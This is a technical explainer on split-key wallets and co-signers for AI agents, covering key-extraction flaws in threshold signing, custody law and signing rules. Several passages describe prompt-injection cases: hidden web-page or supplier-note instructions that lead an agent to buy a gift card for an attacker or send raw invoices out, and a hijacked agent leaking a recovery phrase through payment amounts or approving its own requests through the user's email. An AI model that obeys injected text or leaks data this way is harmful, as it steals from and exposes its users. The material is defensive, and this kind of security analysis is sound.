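The co-signer must keep both its key share and its nonces secret. In joint ECDSA, the attacker already knows the agent's part of the nonce, so only the co-signer's part protects the key. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) notes that even partial nonce leaks across several signatures can expose the key. Predictable nonces exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 signing key.

Splitting the key protects it only if no other copy exists, such as one kept by a dealer. The definition in *DAO to (Anonymous) DAO Transactions* also fixes in advance which participants the attacker controls. An attacker who copies the agent's share in March and the co-signer's in June has the whole key, unless the parties replaced their shares in between.

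The agent must not be able to get the co-signer's share. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, runs its spending rules and signing code where the agent's own code can't reach them. The paper states that the protocol's guarantee is void if a compromised agent can call the signing functions directly. A split key has the same weakness if both shares are on one laptop, because an intruder with full control of it gets both.

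Some proofs need further conditions. Lindell proved the two-party ECDSA protocol secure under standard assumptions when signings happen one after another. A second proof establishes a stronger kind of security but relies on an assumption about Paillier encryption that Lindell calls plausible but non-standard. All such proofs hold only if the software carries out every check in the protocol, and several widely used wallets failed to do so.

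### What each kind of break-in allows

The table assumes a 2-of-2 key and software without such flaws.

| What the attacker controls | What they can sign | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's share | Nothing with the share alone. If they also copied the agent's login to the co-signer, anything the co-signer approves | Until the co-signer rejects the login. The share stays useful to someone who later gets the co-signer's, until the parties replace both |
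| The running agent | Anything the co-signer approves | Until the owner removes the attacker or the co-signer stops answering |
| The co-signer | Nothing alone, but they can approve every request the agent makes, or refuse them all | Until the owner regains control or moves the assets |
| Both | Anything | Permanently, because they can calculate the whole key |
| The channel between them | Nothing, but they can delay or block requests | As long as they can interfere with the connection |

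A thief who copies the agent's share will probably get its login too, because a program that needs both to sign must have access to both. The infostealer that Hudson Rock found took an agent's entire folder. The thief can then pose as the agent from another computer. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes some defences for a design in which a separate keystore signs on the agent's behalf. The agent and the keystore register their public keys in advance, and each session uses up a one-time key, so an attacker can't replay a request from one session in another. The system also records the user's exact prompt before the agent reads any outside material and ties it to the session, so a later prompt injection can't change the recorded request. These defences block outsiders, but a thief who has also copied the agent's registration key can still pose as the agent.

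A break-in at the co-signer causes less damage directly, which is why MacKenzie and Reiter could rely on an untrusted server. An uncompromised agent still requests only legitimate payments. But the user has lost the second check without knowing it, so if a malicious web page later fools the agent, nobody will stop the payment.

An attacker who controls only the channel can't get a different payment signed by changing a request, because the two partial signatures would then be for different messages and the combined signature would fail verification.

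An attacker can also exploit approvals given before the break-in. In the custody system of *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), participants approve messages individually, and each approval publishes a one-time secret for a numbered slot. An attacker who has stolen enough participants' signing keys can reuse those secrets to authorise a different message if all of these participants had already approved something in a slot that is still open. The paper recommends freezing such slots as soon as the theft is discovered. The equivalent for joint signing is to cancel unfinished sessions and discard any signing data prepared in advance.

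### What a $50,000 wallet could lose

An attacker who takes over an agent that has the whole key can empty its wallet in one transaction. If the key is split but the co-signer signs every request, the attacker can still take everything, even though the whole key stays secret. Splitting the key protects the money only if the co-signer sometimes refuses to sign.

If the co-signer signs for no more than $100 a day and the owner stops the attack after three days, the attacker gets at most $300, or 0.6% of a $50,000 wallet. If nobody noticed, the attacker would need 500 days to empty it.

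That $300 depends on the owner noticing within three days and on how the co-signer counts spending. If the limit resets at midnight, a 72-hour attack that starts in the afternoon spans four calendar days and can take $400. The co-signer also has to count tokens at their market value, network fees and standing permissions. A standing permission moves no money when the agent requests it, so a limit that counts only immediate transfers would record it as $0, even if it lets someone withdraw the whole balance later. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing spending caps, lists of approved recipients and the right to revoke access as close to the wallet as possible.

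Now suppose the co-signer is a person with no spending limit who wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent requests. The attacker makes 20 of them. If the person judges each one independently, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If every request is for the full $50,000, the average loss is about $32,000. If a cap limits each request to $2,500, the person approves one request on average, so the average loss is $2,500. A cap on each payment therefore greatly reduces the loss when a careful person reviews the requests.

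The 5% is an assumption for illustration, and the assumption that attempts are independent matters as much. If a disguise either always fooled the person or never did, the attacker's chance of success would stay at 5% however often they reused it. A person who disconnects the agent after refusing three requests limits the attacker to three attempts, which lowers the risk to about 14%. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 5% on later attempts.

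If the attacker can extract the co-signer's share, the $300 limit and the human reviewer both fail, because the attacker can then sign anything without approval.

### A dishonest party inside the protocol

An attacker who controls the agent can also try to learn the co-signer's key share through the signing protocol. In joint ECDSA, the co-signer uses its share in arithmetic on numbers that the agent supplies. The agent can send malformed numbers so that the co-signer's reply, or whether signing succeeds, reveals something about the share. Protocols prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that a number has the right form without revealing anything else about it. If the software omits one of these proofs or checks it incorrectly, the attacker may be able to work out the co-signer's share and calculate the whole key.

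To tamper with the protocol messages, an attacker has to run their own code on the agent's machine or copy its key share and login. A prompt injection that only gets the model to request a payment isn't enough, because an ordinary wallet program writes the messages, not the language model. But many agents can run commands, so an attacker might get one to install the code.

*Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) describes the flaws known as BitForge. All three researchers worked for Fireblocks, which sells joint-signing wallets and disclosed the flaws in August 2023. Fireblocks said the flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers but not its own protocols.

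In GG18 and GG20, two protocols that Gennaro and Goldfeder published in 2018 and 2020, each participant supplies a Paillier modulus, a large number that should be the product of exactly two large primes. The protocols didn't require participants to prove this, so a dishonest one could use a modulus with small factors and extract the others' shares over a series of signatures, none of which failed. With the original settings, the attack took about a million signatures for each other participant. A 2021 revision, meant to close a different and mostly theoretical leak, changed the settings and cut the number to as few as 16. More than ten vendors and open-source libraries were vulnerable. The fix is to require a proof that the modulus has two suitable primes and no small factors.

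The other flaw was that wallets based on Lindell's protocol kept signing after a failed signature, although Lindell's paper said to stop. Makriyannis and colleagues found no implementation that stopped correctly, and counted five affected vendors and libraries. They tested the attack on their own account with the wallet company ZenGo and recovered the server's key share after 256 signatures.

In Lindell's protocol, the party at risk decrypts the result and finishes the signature. If the agent is that party, a compromised agent can't use this attack on the co-signer, but a dishonest co-signer could use it on the agent. Stopping after every failure lets someone lock the wallet by corrupting a single bit in transit, so Makriyannis and colleagues recommend adding a proof that the encrypted partial signature is well formed.

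In December 2022, Makriyannis and colleagues found a worse case at the custody company BitGo, which used its own version of GG18 with all the zero-knowledge proofs left out. An attacker could extract the server's share in one signing session. According to Fireblocks, someone with access to the connection between the two parties could do the same without holding any share, so the table's last row would have been wrong for BitGo's customers. The researchers judged the protocol too broken to patch, and BitGo soon dropped it.

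Researchers at the security firm Verichains found another group of flaws, TSSHOCK. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, reported on their survey. The problem was a proof that participants give about some of their setup numbers. A cheat can pass one round of the proof half the time, so software normally runs 128 rounds. Verichains lists three mistakes:

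- Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains, ran a single round.
- Libraries from Axelar, ING Bank and ZenGo replaced the rounds with one large challenge, which isn't safe for numbers of this kind.
- BNB Chain's tss-lib and several projects based on it joined numbers together ambiguously before hashing them, so two different lists could give the same hash.

One dishonest participant could extract a key after one or two signatures without causing any failures. An auditor had reported the ambiguous hashing in 2019 but rated it low severity. BNB Chain fixed the hashing with an unambiguous format. Axelar's and ING's libraries were still flawed when Verichains published its list, and ZenGo declined to fix code that its products no longer used. Verichains advised users of vulnerable wallets to create new keys and move their assets even after installing a fix, since someone might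 already have stolen the old key.

A protocol with a security proof can have the same kind of gap. CGGMP21 is a successor to GG20. Varlakov's *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* describes how the instructions in its 2021 paper left out one step in checking the proof about the Paillier modulus, although the security proof assumed that step. The wallet company Dfns followed the instructions, so its code lacked the step too, and a single dishonest signer could reconstruct the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66016* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 0.6.3 of Dfns's library added the missing step. Dfns reported no losses and said that more than 99% of its customers used a different protocol.

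Varlakov also describes a forgery that doesn't require stealing a share. To save time, some wallets compute part of a signature before they receive the message. If the co-signer then receives only a hash, an attacker can get it to sign a specially crafted one and convert the result into a valid signature on a message that nobody approved. Dfns couldn't fix this inside the protocol, so version 0.7 of its newer library, cggmp24, blocks the use of these precomputed signatures with hash-only signing. This is another reason for the co-signer to receive the full message and compute the hash itself.

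On 15 May 2026 a thief used flaws in joint signing to take about $10.7 million from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. A group of independently run computers, called nodes, signs jointly for each of its five vaults, and anyone who puts up enough money can run a node. The attacker's node had joined two days earlier, according to THORChain's first report. According to its second report, the attacker used the node to make 864 signings fail and learned a little about the other nodes' shares each time, until he or she could calculate one vault's key.

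THORChain identified three flaws. The software checked each Paillier modulus for a few tiny factors but didn't require proof that the modulus had only two factors. It checked two halves of another proof without making sure they belonged together. The random number meant to hide a secret value came from too small a range. Binance had fixed all three flaws in the original tss-lib by 2024, but THORChain ran an older copy. Its team had checked for BitForge and TSSHOCK in late 2025 and concluded that neither applied. The modulus flaw alone would have given the attacker about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning something from each session. The other two flaws made the attack reliable, which nobody had published.

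THORChain's nodes simulate each payment before signing and refuse if it would leave the vault short. A co-signer would apply the same kind of rule for an agent, but the rule didn't stop this theft because the thief signed alone. A co-signer with a single agent could at least have noticed 864 failures, and THORChain has since begun monitoring failures for each node. It also patched the software and plans to replace GG20 with a scheme that doesn't use Paillier, such as a descendant of Doerner and colleagues' protocol. THORChain needed two cryptographers working with the best AI models of the time to reproduce the attack, but that difficulty offers little reassurance because the models keep improving.

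Avoiding Paillier removes most of these flaws but not every risk. Trail of Bits' *Don’t overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) reports that in some software based on oblivious transfer, a dishonest participant could recover the key by selectively making signings fail. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw that also affected some FROST software. During key creation, one participant could secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign, which could lock up the funds. Owners can detect this by making a test signature with each pair of shares before sending money to a new wallet.

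In *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026), Galansky, one of the BitForge researchers, warns against using GG18 and GG20, and names libraries from ZenGo, Unbound and Coinbase that are no longer maintained. Schnorr signing is safer for an agent where the network accepts it, because it needs much simpler mathematics. For ECDSA, the user should choose a maintained library, install its updates promptly and have the co-signer stop after repeated failures. Stopping after failures wouldn't catch TSSHOCK or the 16-signature attack, which don't cause any.

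### Harms that need no key

Splitting the private key doesn't limit what the agent can do without it. Many agents store passwords and access tokens, which are strings that log software in to a service. An attacker who copies a token for the user's email or cloud server can use it until the service cancels it. If a token permits withdrawals from a cryptocurrency exchange account, the attacker can take the money in that account without a signature from the split key, because the exchange holds the keys to its own wallets.

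The attacker can also read whatever the agent can read, including messages, customer records and business plans, and send copies elsewhere. The co-signer won't notice, since none of this involves a signing request.

An attacker can also do damage through the text the agent writes. They can have the agent email a supplier with new bank details, or write a convincing explanation for a fraudulent payment and send it to the person who has to approve it. In the Grok theft, a public reply was enough to trigger the transfer, and requiring a second key share would have stopped it only if the holder of that share had questioned the request.

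Finally, the co-signer can't take back a signature or a decryption. A standing permission remains valid until it expires or the owner revokes it on the network. The attacker may also have a signed payment that they haven't submitted yet. On Ethereum, the owner can cancel it by getting another transaction with the same serial number accepted first, because the network accepts only one transaction per number from an ordinary account. A signed contract can't be cancelled this way, and customers' machines will keep accepting a malicious software update unless they check a list of revoked signatures.

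## Who should hold the other share, the user or a third party?

The user is the safest co-signer if payments can wait for approval, because no outsider learns about the payments or can block them. An agent that has to pay when the user is unavailable needs a co-signer that is always online, usually a company's service or a network of nodes. Giving the user a third share can keep them involved, but if any two shares are enough to sign, the agent and the service can sign without the user.

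In each arrangement in the table, the agent holds one share. Nobody can sign alone as long as the holders are really separate.

| Who holds the rest | Who can block a payment | Who could steal together | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's phone or hardware device | The agent or the user | No outsider. A thief must take over both the agent and the device | Nothing |
| A company | The agent or the company | The company's staff and whoever controls the agent | Every request |
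| Eight nodes, five of which must agree | The agent, or any four nodes | Any five nodes and whoever controls the agent | Every request a node checks |
| The user and a service (2-of-3) | Any two of the three | Any two of the three | Every request sent to the service |

### The user's own device

A user whose phone holds the second share can stop a compromised agent by doing nothing.

Few products pair an agent with its user this directly. One example is a skill listed on ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills. It needs at least two signing nodes, one run by a human and one for the agent. ClawHub flags the skill as suspicious, so its mention here is not a recommendation.

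More often the agent holds no share and only proposes transactions. Vultisig's *The Custody Wars Are Over. Everyone Lost* (2026), a wallet company's comparison of its own product with its rivals', describes a "secure vault" in which the user's devices hold all the shares, typically with two of three needed to sign. It also describes Ledger's tools for agents, which let an agent prepare a transaction that a person must then approve on a hardware device. The Ledger device holds the whole key instead of a share, but here too a hijacked agent can only propose transactions. Giving the agent a share does have one advantage, which is that a thief who steals the user's devices still needs the agent to sign.

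The phone's share also has to be out of the agent's reach. Cobo, a company that stores digital assets for clients, lets users back up their phone's share to Google Drive or iCloud, encrypted with a passphrase. An agent that manages the user's files could read that backup, leaving only the passphrase to protect the share.

### A company's signing service

Cobo sells a wallet in which the agent's machine holds one share and Cobo holds the other. According to Cobo's *MPC model*, a page of the wallet's manual, both must take part in every transaction. When the user pairs the wallet with a phone app, the phone and Cobo create a second pair of shares, which they use to sign the user's own payments. The agent and Cobo sign the agent's payments with the first pair.

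This wallet has three holders, but it isn't 2-of-3, because the agent and the phone can't sign without Cobo. Suppose that the agent-Cobo and phone-Cobo pairs control the same key, as Cobo's terms imply, and that the key is 42, with arithmetic modulo 101 as before. The agent could hold 11 and Cobo 31, which add up to 42. The phone could hold 60 and Cobo 83, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101. The agent and the phone together would have only 11 and 60, which are compatible with every possible key.

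Cobo can therefore block any payment. In its terms of service, Cobo (2026) reserves the right to freeze an account without notice after a suspicious transaction, demand identity documents, and share transaction data with the authorities. It also promises that the user can rebuild the whole key without Cobo's help, through a function called key export. In the example above, the user's two shares wouldn't be enough for that without something more, such as a copy of Cobo's share received in advance. Cobo's description of the two pairs doesn't mention one. If such a copy exists, a thief who gets both it and the phone's share has the key.

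Before pairing, the user has no share. The agent counts as the wallet's owner and has no spending limits, so a hijacked agent could empty the wallet. Cobo warns users not to keep real money in an unpaired wallet.

Cobo's launch announcement doesn't distinguish between these arrangements. It describes the user, the agent and Cobo as signing jointly, but according to the manual, the agent can make payments without the user. Cobo's *Custodial model* describes a second mode, in which Cobo holds the whole key in tamper-resistant hardware and typically keeps about 95% of assets offline. This mode is available on request according to the manual, but the April 2026 terms describe it as a future release.

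In WaaP, a wallet from the company human.tech, the agent holds no share of the key. The user holds one share, and a secure enclave (a hardware-isolated area of a server's processor) holds the other, according to human.tech's *Would You Trust an AI Agent With Your Private Key?* (2026). The agent logs in with an API key (a password for programs) and requests signatures. Software in the enclave checks each request against spending limits and a list of permitted contracts.

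In human.tech's example, an agent trades at 4 a.m. within a $2,000 limit while the user sleeps. If every signature needs the user's share, some machine must be using that share without the user. human.tech's pages conflict about where the share is kept. The product page shows one share on the user's device, but also says that the enclave generates the signing keys and never sends them to the device. *WaaP CLI and Skills* says that the command-line tool for agents uses two-party computation and exposes no private key to the agent or the server. If that tool keeps the user's share on the agent's machine, an intruder there can copy it. If both shares are in the enclave, whoever controls the enclave can sign alone. Buyers should ask human.tech where each share is kept.

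What an agent's login can do often matters more than whether the agent holds a share. MetaMask, a wallet developer, notes in its documentation that moving a key into an enclave adds no security if the agent has a secret that makes the enclave sign. The enclave helps once it also enforces rules. Vultisig's "fast vault" has the same problem with a split key. The agent holds one share and Vultisig's server holds the other, but the server signs whenever it receives the vault's password, which the agent also has. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore sign anything. Vultisig recommends the fast vault only for limited day-to-day amounts. Yet when comparing itself with rivals, it claims that a compromised agent server gives the attacker nothing, which is true only of its "secure vault".

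### A network of nodes

A network of operators can replace the single company, so that none of them can approve or block a request alone. Mysten Labs, which developed the Sui blockchain, launched such a network in June 2026 as part of its encryption service, Seal. Ruby Nodes (2026), one of the operators, lists eight, including Mysten Labs. Five must cooperate to answer a request, so any four can block it.

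Seal splits a decryption key among several operators and doesn't sign anything. According to Sui's *Seal Design*, the user encrypts data and links it to a small program on the Sui blockchain that defines who may read it. When an agent requests access, the operators check the request against that program. According to Sui's *Introducing the Decentralized Seal Key Server, Now live on Testnet*, each operator then returns an encrypted partial response, a server called an aggregator combines the responses without being able to read them, and the agent's machine decrypts the result.

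The agent holds no share of the network's master key, but it receives the complete decryption key for that piece of data. If the data is a wallet's private key, the agent ends up with the whole wallet key, just as if the key had been reassembled from shares. Mysten Labs advertises Seal for agent payments within limits set by the user, but the published design covers access to encrypted data, so a developer would need another mechanism to enforce a limit on each payment.

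Operators can see who asks for which key, but not the data it decrypts. The program that sets the rules is another weak point, because if its owner has kept the right to upgrade it, they can change who gets access at any time. The change would be public, but it wouldn't need the operators' approval. The network's membership can also change without anyone re-encrypting the data, so a user who trusts today's eight operators may later depend on others.

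A network's security depends on how independent its nodes are. If each of the eight nodes has a 5% chance of being broken into during a year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least five are broken into is about 0.0015%, or 1 in 65,000. But if all eight run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw in it that opens every node, the risk is at least 1 in 100, about 650 times higher. Adding more nodes with the same software won't reduce that risk.

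THORChain's nodes had separate operators but the same flawed signing software, so the thief didn't need any of them to collude.

### Agent, user and service

In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the agent, the user and a service hold one share each, and any two can sign. The three pairs have different uses and risks:

- The agent and the user can sign if the service breaks down, freezes the account or goes out of business. The service can't stop them, so its spending limits don't apply to payments that the user approves.
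- The user and the service can move the money to safety if the agent fails or an attacker hijacks it. A thief with the user's phone and login could do the same.
- The agent and the service can pay while the user sleeps. They can also empty the wallet without the user, who has no veto unless the service has agreed to respect one.

In a 2-of-3 arrangement, a hijacked agent needs only one more signature, so the user and the service must both refuse a fraudulent request to stop it. Suppose each wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent requests, independently of the other. If the user is the only co-signer, a fraudulent request succeeds 5% of the time. With 2-of-3, the attacker can try both, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If all three have to sign, it falls to 0.05² = 0.25%, but then any one of the three can block every payment.

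If the user's share is kept offline as a spare, the service is the only check on the agent. According to WaaP's comparison of rival wallets, the agent and the server in a product called AgentaOS can sign without the user, whose share is only for recovery. WaaP is a competitor, but any 2-of-3 design works this way if the user's share stays offline.

Designers who want to require the user's consent for every payment can split the key into four shares, require three to sign, and give two to the user and one each to the agent and the service. The user can then sign with either the agent or the service, but those two can't sign without the user. But if the user loses both shares, the key is lost. Cobo's wallet has the same structure with Cobo in the user's place, so nothing can be signed without Cobo.

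A joint signature also looks the same whichever pair of share holders made it, so after a theft the user can't tell from the blockchain whether the service signed. The service's logs might show whether it did, but the user would have to trust the service to have kept them accurately.

On 28 October 2026, Google presented Multi-Party Compute, a similar system for banks rather than agents. Mint's *Google’s new crypto security system explained* (2026) reports that large financial institutions are testing it privately, that software checks each transaction against set rules, and that Google plans to sell it from early 2027. *Google Previews Multi-Party Compute, a Key-Splitting Crypto Custody System for Banks* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that a bank could keep one share on its own hardware, another in Google Cloud and a third with a rival cloud company, and require two of the three to sign. The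 two cloud companies would then hold enough shares to sign without the bank. Google says it can't access the keys, but Chowdhary points out that this assurance comes from Google itself, not from an independent audit.

### What independence requires

The shares need to be on different machines, but one company can still control more than one of them. MPCVault splits a key three ways and needs all three shares to sign. The user's device holds one, and the company keeps the other two on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, in enclaves of different designs. Using two designs protects against a flaw in one of them, but the company controls both shares, so the user's share is the only independent check on the company. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets developers choose a 2-of-2 wallet in which the key is split between two signing nodes, both hosted by Circle.

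Different operators can still share a weakness if they use the same software or, like the wallets with the BitForge flaws, the same protocols. An agent and a co-signer have to run compatible protocols, so they can't avoid this risk completely, but the co-signer can check requests with separately written software.

Fireblocks says each of the three machines in its system checks the transaction and the rules before signing, which is better than having one machine check while the others follow its decision. But if all three get their rules from the same administrator's account, someone who breaks into that account could change the rules for all of them.

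The easiest mistake to make is giving the agent access to an account that can approve its transactions. human.tech's wallet lets users approve unusual transactions by Telegram, email or a notification service, and many people give their agents access to those accounts. A hijacked agent that can read and answer the user's email may be able to approve its own request, even though the shares are on different machines run by different people. It may also be able to get into a co-signing service that resets passwords by email. Approval requests should go to a device or account that the agent can't open, and the agent's login shouldn't let it change the spending limits.

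### The co-signer in law

A company that holds one share may count as a custodian, a firm that holds assets for clients. In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) defines custody as safekeeping or controlling clients' crypto-assets or the means of access to them, such as private keys. A custodian needs authorisation and is liable for assets that clients lose through an incident attributable to it, up to the assets' market value.

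MiCA's preamble exempts providers of non-custodial wallets, but the regulation has no specific rule for key shares. A service that can sign only together with the user has a good argument that it isn't in control. The argument is weaker if the service can sign with the agent and without the user, and weaker still if it also hosts the agent, because both shares are on its machines.

In May 2019, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued guidance that covered wallets needing two complete keys, one held by the owner and one by a provider. FinCEN concluded that a provider that only adds the second authorisation isn't a money transmitter, because it lacks "total independent control" over the money. A provider that has such control is a money transmitter, whatever it calls itself. The same reasoning seems to apply to a provider that holds one share of a split key.

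State law can be stricter. California's Digital Financial Assets Law, with licensing due from July 2026, defines control as the power to carry out a transaction unilaterally or to "prevent indefinitely" one. A 2-of-2 co-signer can't carry out a transaction alone, but it can block one indefinitely by never responding. The law has exemptions, so some co-signers may not need a licence. The definition also makes it legally important for users to have an exit route. If Cobo's users really can export their keys without its help, Cobo can't block them indefinitely. Cobo calls its split-key wallet non-custodial, but a regulator might disagree.

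EU rules for signatures on documents depend on who controls the signing, not who holds the assets. Under the eIDAS regulation, an advanced electronic signature must be made with signing data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use "under his sole control". A qualified signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, must also come from a certified device. A person can have sole control without holding every part of the key, as long as nobody else can sign in their name.

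Smart-ID, an Estonian service that splits the signing key between the user's phone and a server, shows that a split key can meet this standard. Users enter a PIN on their phones for every signature, and the server can't sign without the phone. Smart-ID obtained certification for qualified signatures in 2018, and its operator, SK ID Solutions, has counted more than three million users in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a split key, although these users sign for themselves rather than delegating to an agent.

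An agent that held the phone's share and knew the PIN could produce signatures in the user's name that pass every technical check. But the agent could then sign without the user, which sole control is meant to prevent. The same objection applies to a 2-of-3 arrangement in which the agent and a service can sign a contract without the user. US law is more permissive. The federal E-SIGN Act allows software to form a contract as long as its actions are legally attributable to the person the contract binds. Cobo's terms attribute the agent's actions to the user and make the user responsible for all of them, including those the user didn't intend. For a contract that needs a qualified signature in the EU, the agent can prepare the document, but the user should read it and enter the PIN.

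## How does the co-signer decide whether to sign?

Whoever holds the second share has to recognise harmful requests from an agent that an attacker may control. A careful co-signer therefore ignores the agent's description of the transaction and reads the transaction itself. It then applies the user's signing rules, and asks a person or a second AI model about payments that the rules don't settle.

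### From request to signature

Suppose a small business has an agent with a $50,000 wallet, and the agent tries to pay a supplier $40 in USDC, a digital dollar, on Ethereum. It sends the co-signer an unsigned transaction and a note that reads "monthly hosting bill".

The transaction has a field for the recipient and one for the amount of ether, but neither describes the payment. The recipient field contains the address of the USDC contract, the program that records who owns how many USDC, and the ether amount is zero. The payment itself is in a third field, as 68 bytes of data:

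| Bytes | Content (in hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | a9059cbb | Transfer tokens |
| 5–36 | Zeros, then the supplier's address | To this recipient |
| 37–68 | Zeros, then 2625a00 | 40,000,000 units |

USDC amounts are in millionths of a dollar, so 40,000,000 units are $40. The co-signer has to get this unit from its own records. If it relied on the agent, and the agent said billionths, it would read a $40,000 payment as $40.

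The first four bytes matter just as much. If they were 095ea7b3, the same data would give the recipient standing permission to withdraw $40 later. A co-signer that read only the address and amount wouldn't notice the difference.

The request then goes through six steps:

1. The co-signer decodes the bytes with its own software. It encodes the result again and checks that it gets the same bytes, so that nothing is left over that it hasn't understood.
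2. It compares the decoded payment with the signing rules.
3. It deducts the payment from the daily allowance before signing. If it did so afterwards, an attacker could send three $50 requests at once and get them all past a $100 limit.
4. If the rules require approval, it shows the decoded payment to the user and waits.
5. It computes the hash from the same bytes and produces a partial signature for that hash only.
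6. The agent adds its own partial signature and submits the payment to the network.

The note about the hosting bill doesn't affect this. Changing the recipient after step 4 doesn't help an attacker, because the two partial signatures would no longer match.

Joint signing does not itself check whether a message should be signed. The FROST specification on the IETF's website lists "Input Message Validation" among its security considerations, but the signing steps work just as well on a harmful message.

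The co-signer should refuse anything it can't fully decode, such as a bare hash or a call to an unfamiliar contract. This includes messages that aren't transactions, since some tokens accept a signed message as a standing permission. The agent therefore can't use a new service until someone configures the co-signer to decode requests to it, but signing based on someone else's summary is worse. In the Bybit theft, the signers relied on a falsified display.

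When a key signs software, the co-signer also needs to check more than a file name or a short command, because neither reveals what the code does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" and thereby authorises whatever the script contains. A co-signer for software updates could build the program from source code that a developer has reviewed, and sign only if the result matches the agent's file.

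### Signing rules

The owner of the business might give the co-signer these rules:

| Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Sign only USDC transfers on Ethereum. Refuse standing permissions and everything else. |
| Recipient | Pay only the six addresses that the owner has entered on her phone. |
| Amount | Sign payments up to $50 without asking. Ask the owner about larger ones, and refuse any above $2,500. Refuse network fees above $5. |
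| Rate | Sign at most five payments and $100 in any 24 hours without asking. |
| Expiry | Refuse everything after 31 January 2027 unless the owner renews the rules. An approval lapses after ten minutes. |
| Changes | Accept changes only from the owner's phone, and wait 24 hours before loosening a limit. |

The rules depend on each other. Without the rate limit, an attacker could get around the limit on each payment by splitting $5,000 into a hundred payments of $50. Without the fee limit, an attacker could waste the wallet's ether by offering the network an absurdly high fee. The recipient list protects most against theft, because it blocks payments of any size to the thief's own address. The expiry date protects an owner who has forgotten that the agent is still running.

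Ordinary code can apply all of these rules, and it should, because language models make mistakes even at sorting actions into types. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a model classified software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting files. When Yan simulated a rule that blocked one kind of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

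### A harmful payment that satisfies every rule

Suppose one of the six approved addresses belongs to an online shop where the business buys office supplies. A web page with hidden instructions makes the agent order a $45 gift card from that shop and have the code emailed to the attacker. The co-signer signs because the request is for a USDC transfer to a listed recipient, is below $50, and is the first of the day. The transaction bytes don't show what is being bought or who will receive it. The attacker can do this twice a day until the owner checks her receipts.

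*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using the example of a file. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send the file, the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

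Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A co-signer could use such a record to learn what a payment was for. But this works only if the attacker can't alter the record, so it helps against prompt injection but not against someone who controls the machine that stores it.

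The user's instructions also affect how likely an attack is to succeed. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested hidden instructions that made shopping agents buy things. The user's request gave the agent permission to buy with saved account details and put it under time pressure. Removing either the permission or the time pressure lowered the attack's success rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. The experiments used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer leading models, but the reason for the effect isn't specific to them. An agent that may buy whatever seems useful can make a harmful purchase without exceeding its instructions.

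### Buterin's $100 limit

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin proposes letting an agent connected to an Ethereum wallet spend up to $100 a day without human confirmation. For risky actions, he wants both a human and a language model to agree, and would let the human overrule the model only with much more effort or after a delay. He doesn't connect the two rules, but together they suggest that payments above the daily limit should need both approvals. He offers $100 as a reasonable figure for avoiding large losses but doesn't calculate it, so someone with $500 in a wallet should choose a lower limit.

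The proposal puts a program between the agent and the wallet and doesn't require a split key, but a co-signer can apply the same rules. Buterin already does something similar with his messages. His agent can read them and write to him freely, but he has to confirm anything it sends to other people.

He also recommends limiting the number of payments and the data attached to them, because an agent could use transactions to leak private information. Blockchains are public, so an attacker could read the information no matter who receives the payments. A USDC amount has six digits after the decimal point, which can carry about 20 bits of information. A 12-word recovery phrase for another wallet contains 128 bits, so a hijacked agent could leak it in seven payments totaling less than $7. The rule set above would spread those payments over two days, and requiring amounts in whole cents would slow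 the leak further.

Buterin requires two approvals because people and models fail in different ways. People are absent-minded and don't study databases of known scams, while attackers can optimise their text against a particular model. When he tested his own setup with a fraudulent email, the model refused to send it at first and warned him the second time. But that model was the agent itself, and a hijacked agent's approval is worthless, so the approving model has to be a separate one.

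### What people notice when they approve

A phone screen has room for a name, an amount and perhaps the date of the last payment. The owner can answer a question like "Pay the hosting company $40?" from those details, because she knows whether she has a hosting company and roughly what it charges. She can't use them to judge a contract's code or a long series of steps that led to the request.

People are also bad at checking addresses. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters, and many people compare only the first and last few. An attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to generate an address that matches the first four and last four characters of another, which is feasible on a home computer. The co-signer should therefore show the name the user saved for the address, and never a name supplied by the agent.

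Recent measurements suggest that people miss many dangerous requests when they review an agent's actions. The worst figures are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that traditionally asked users to approve its commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

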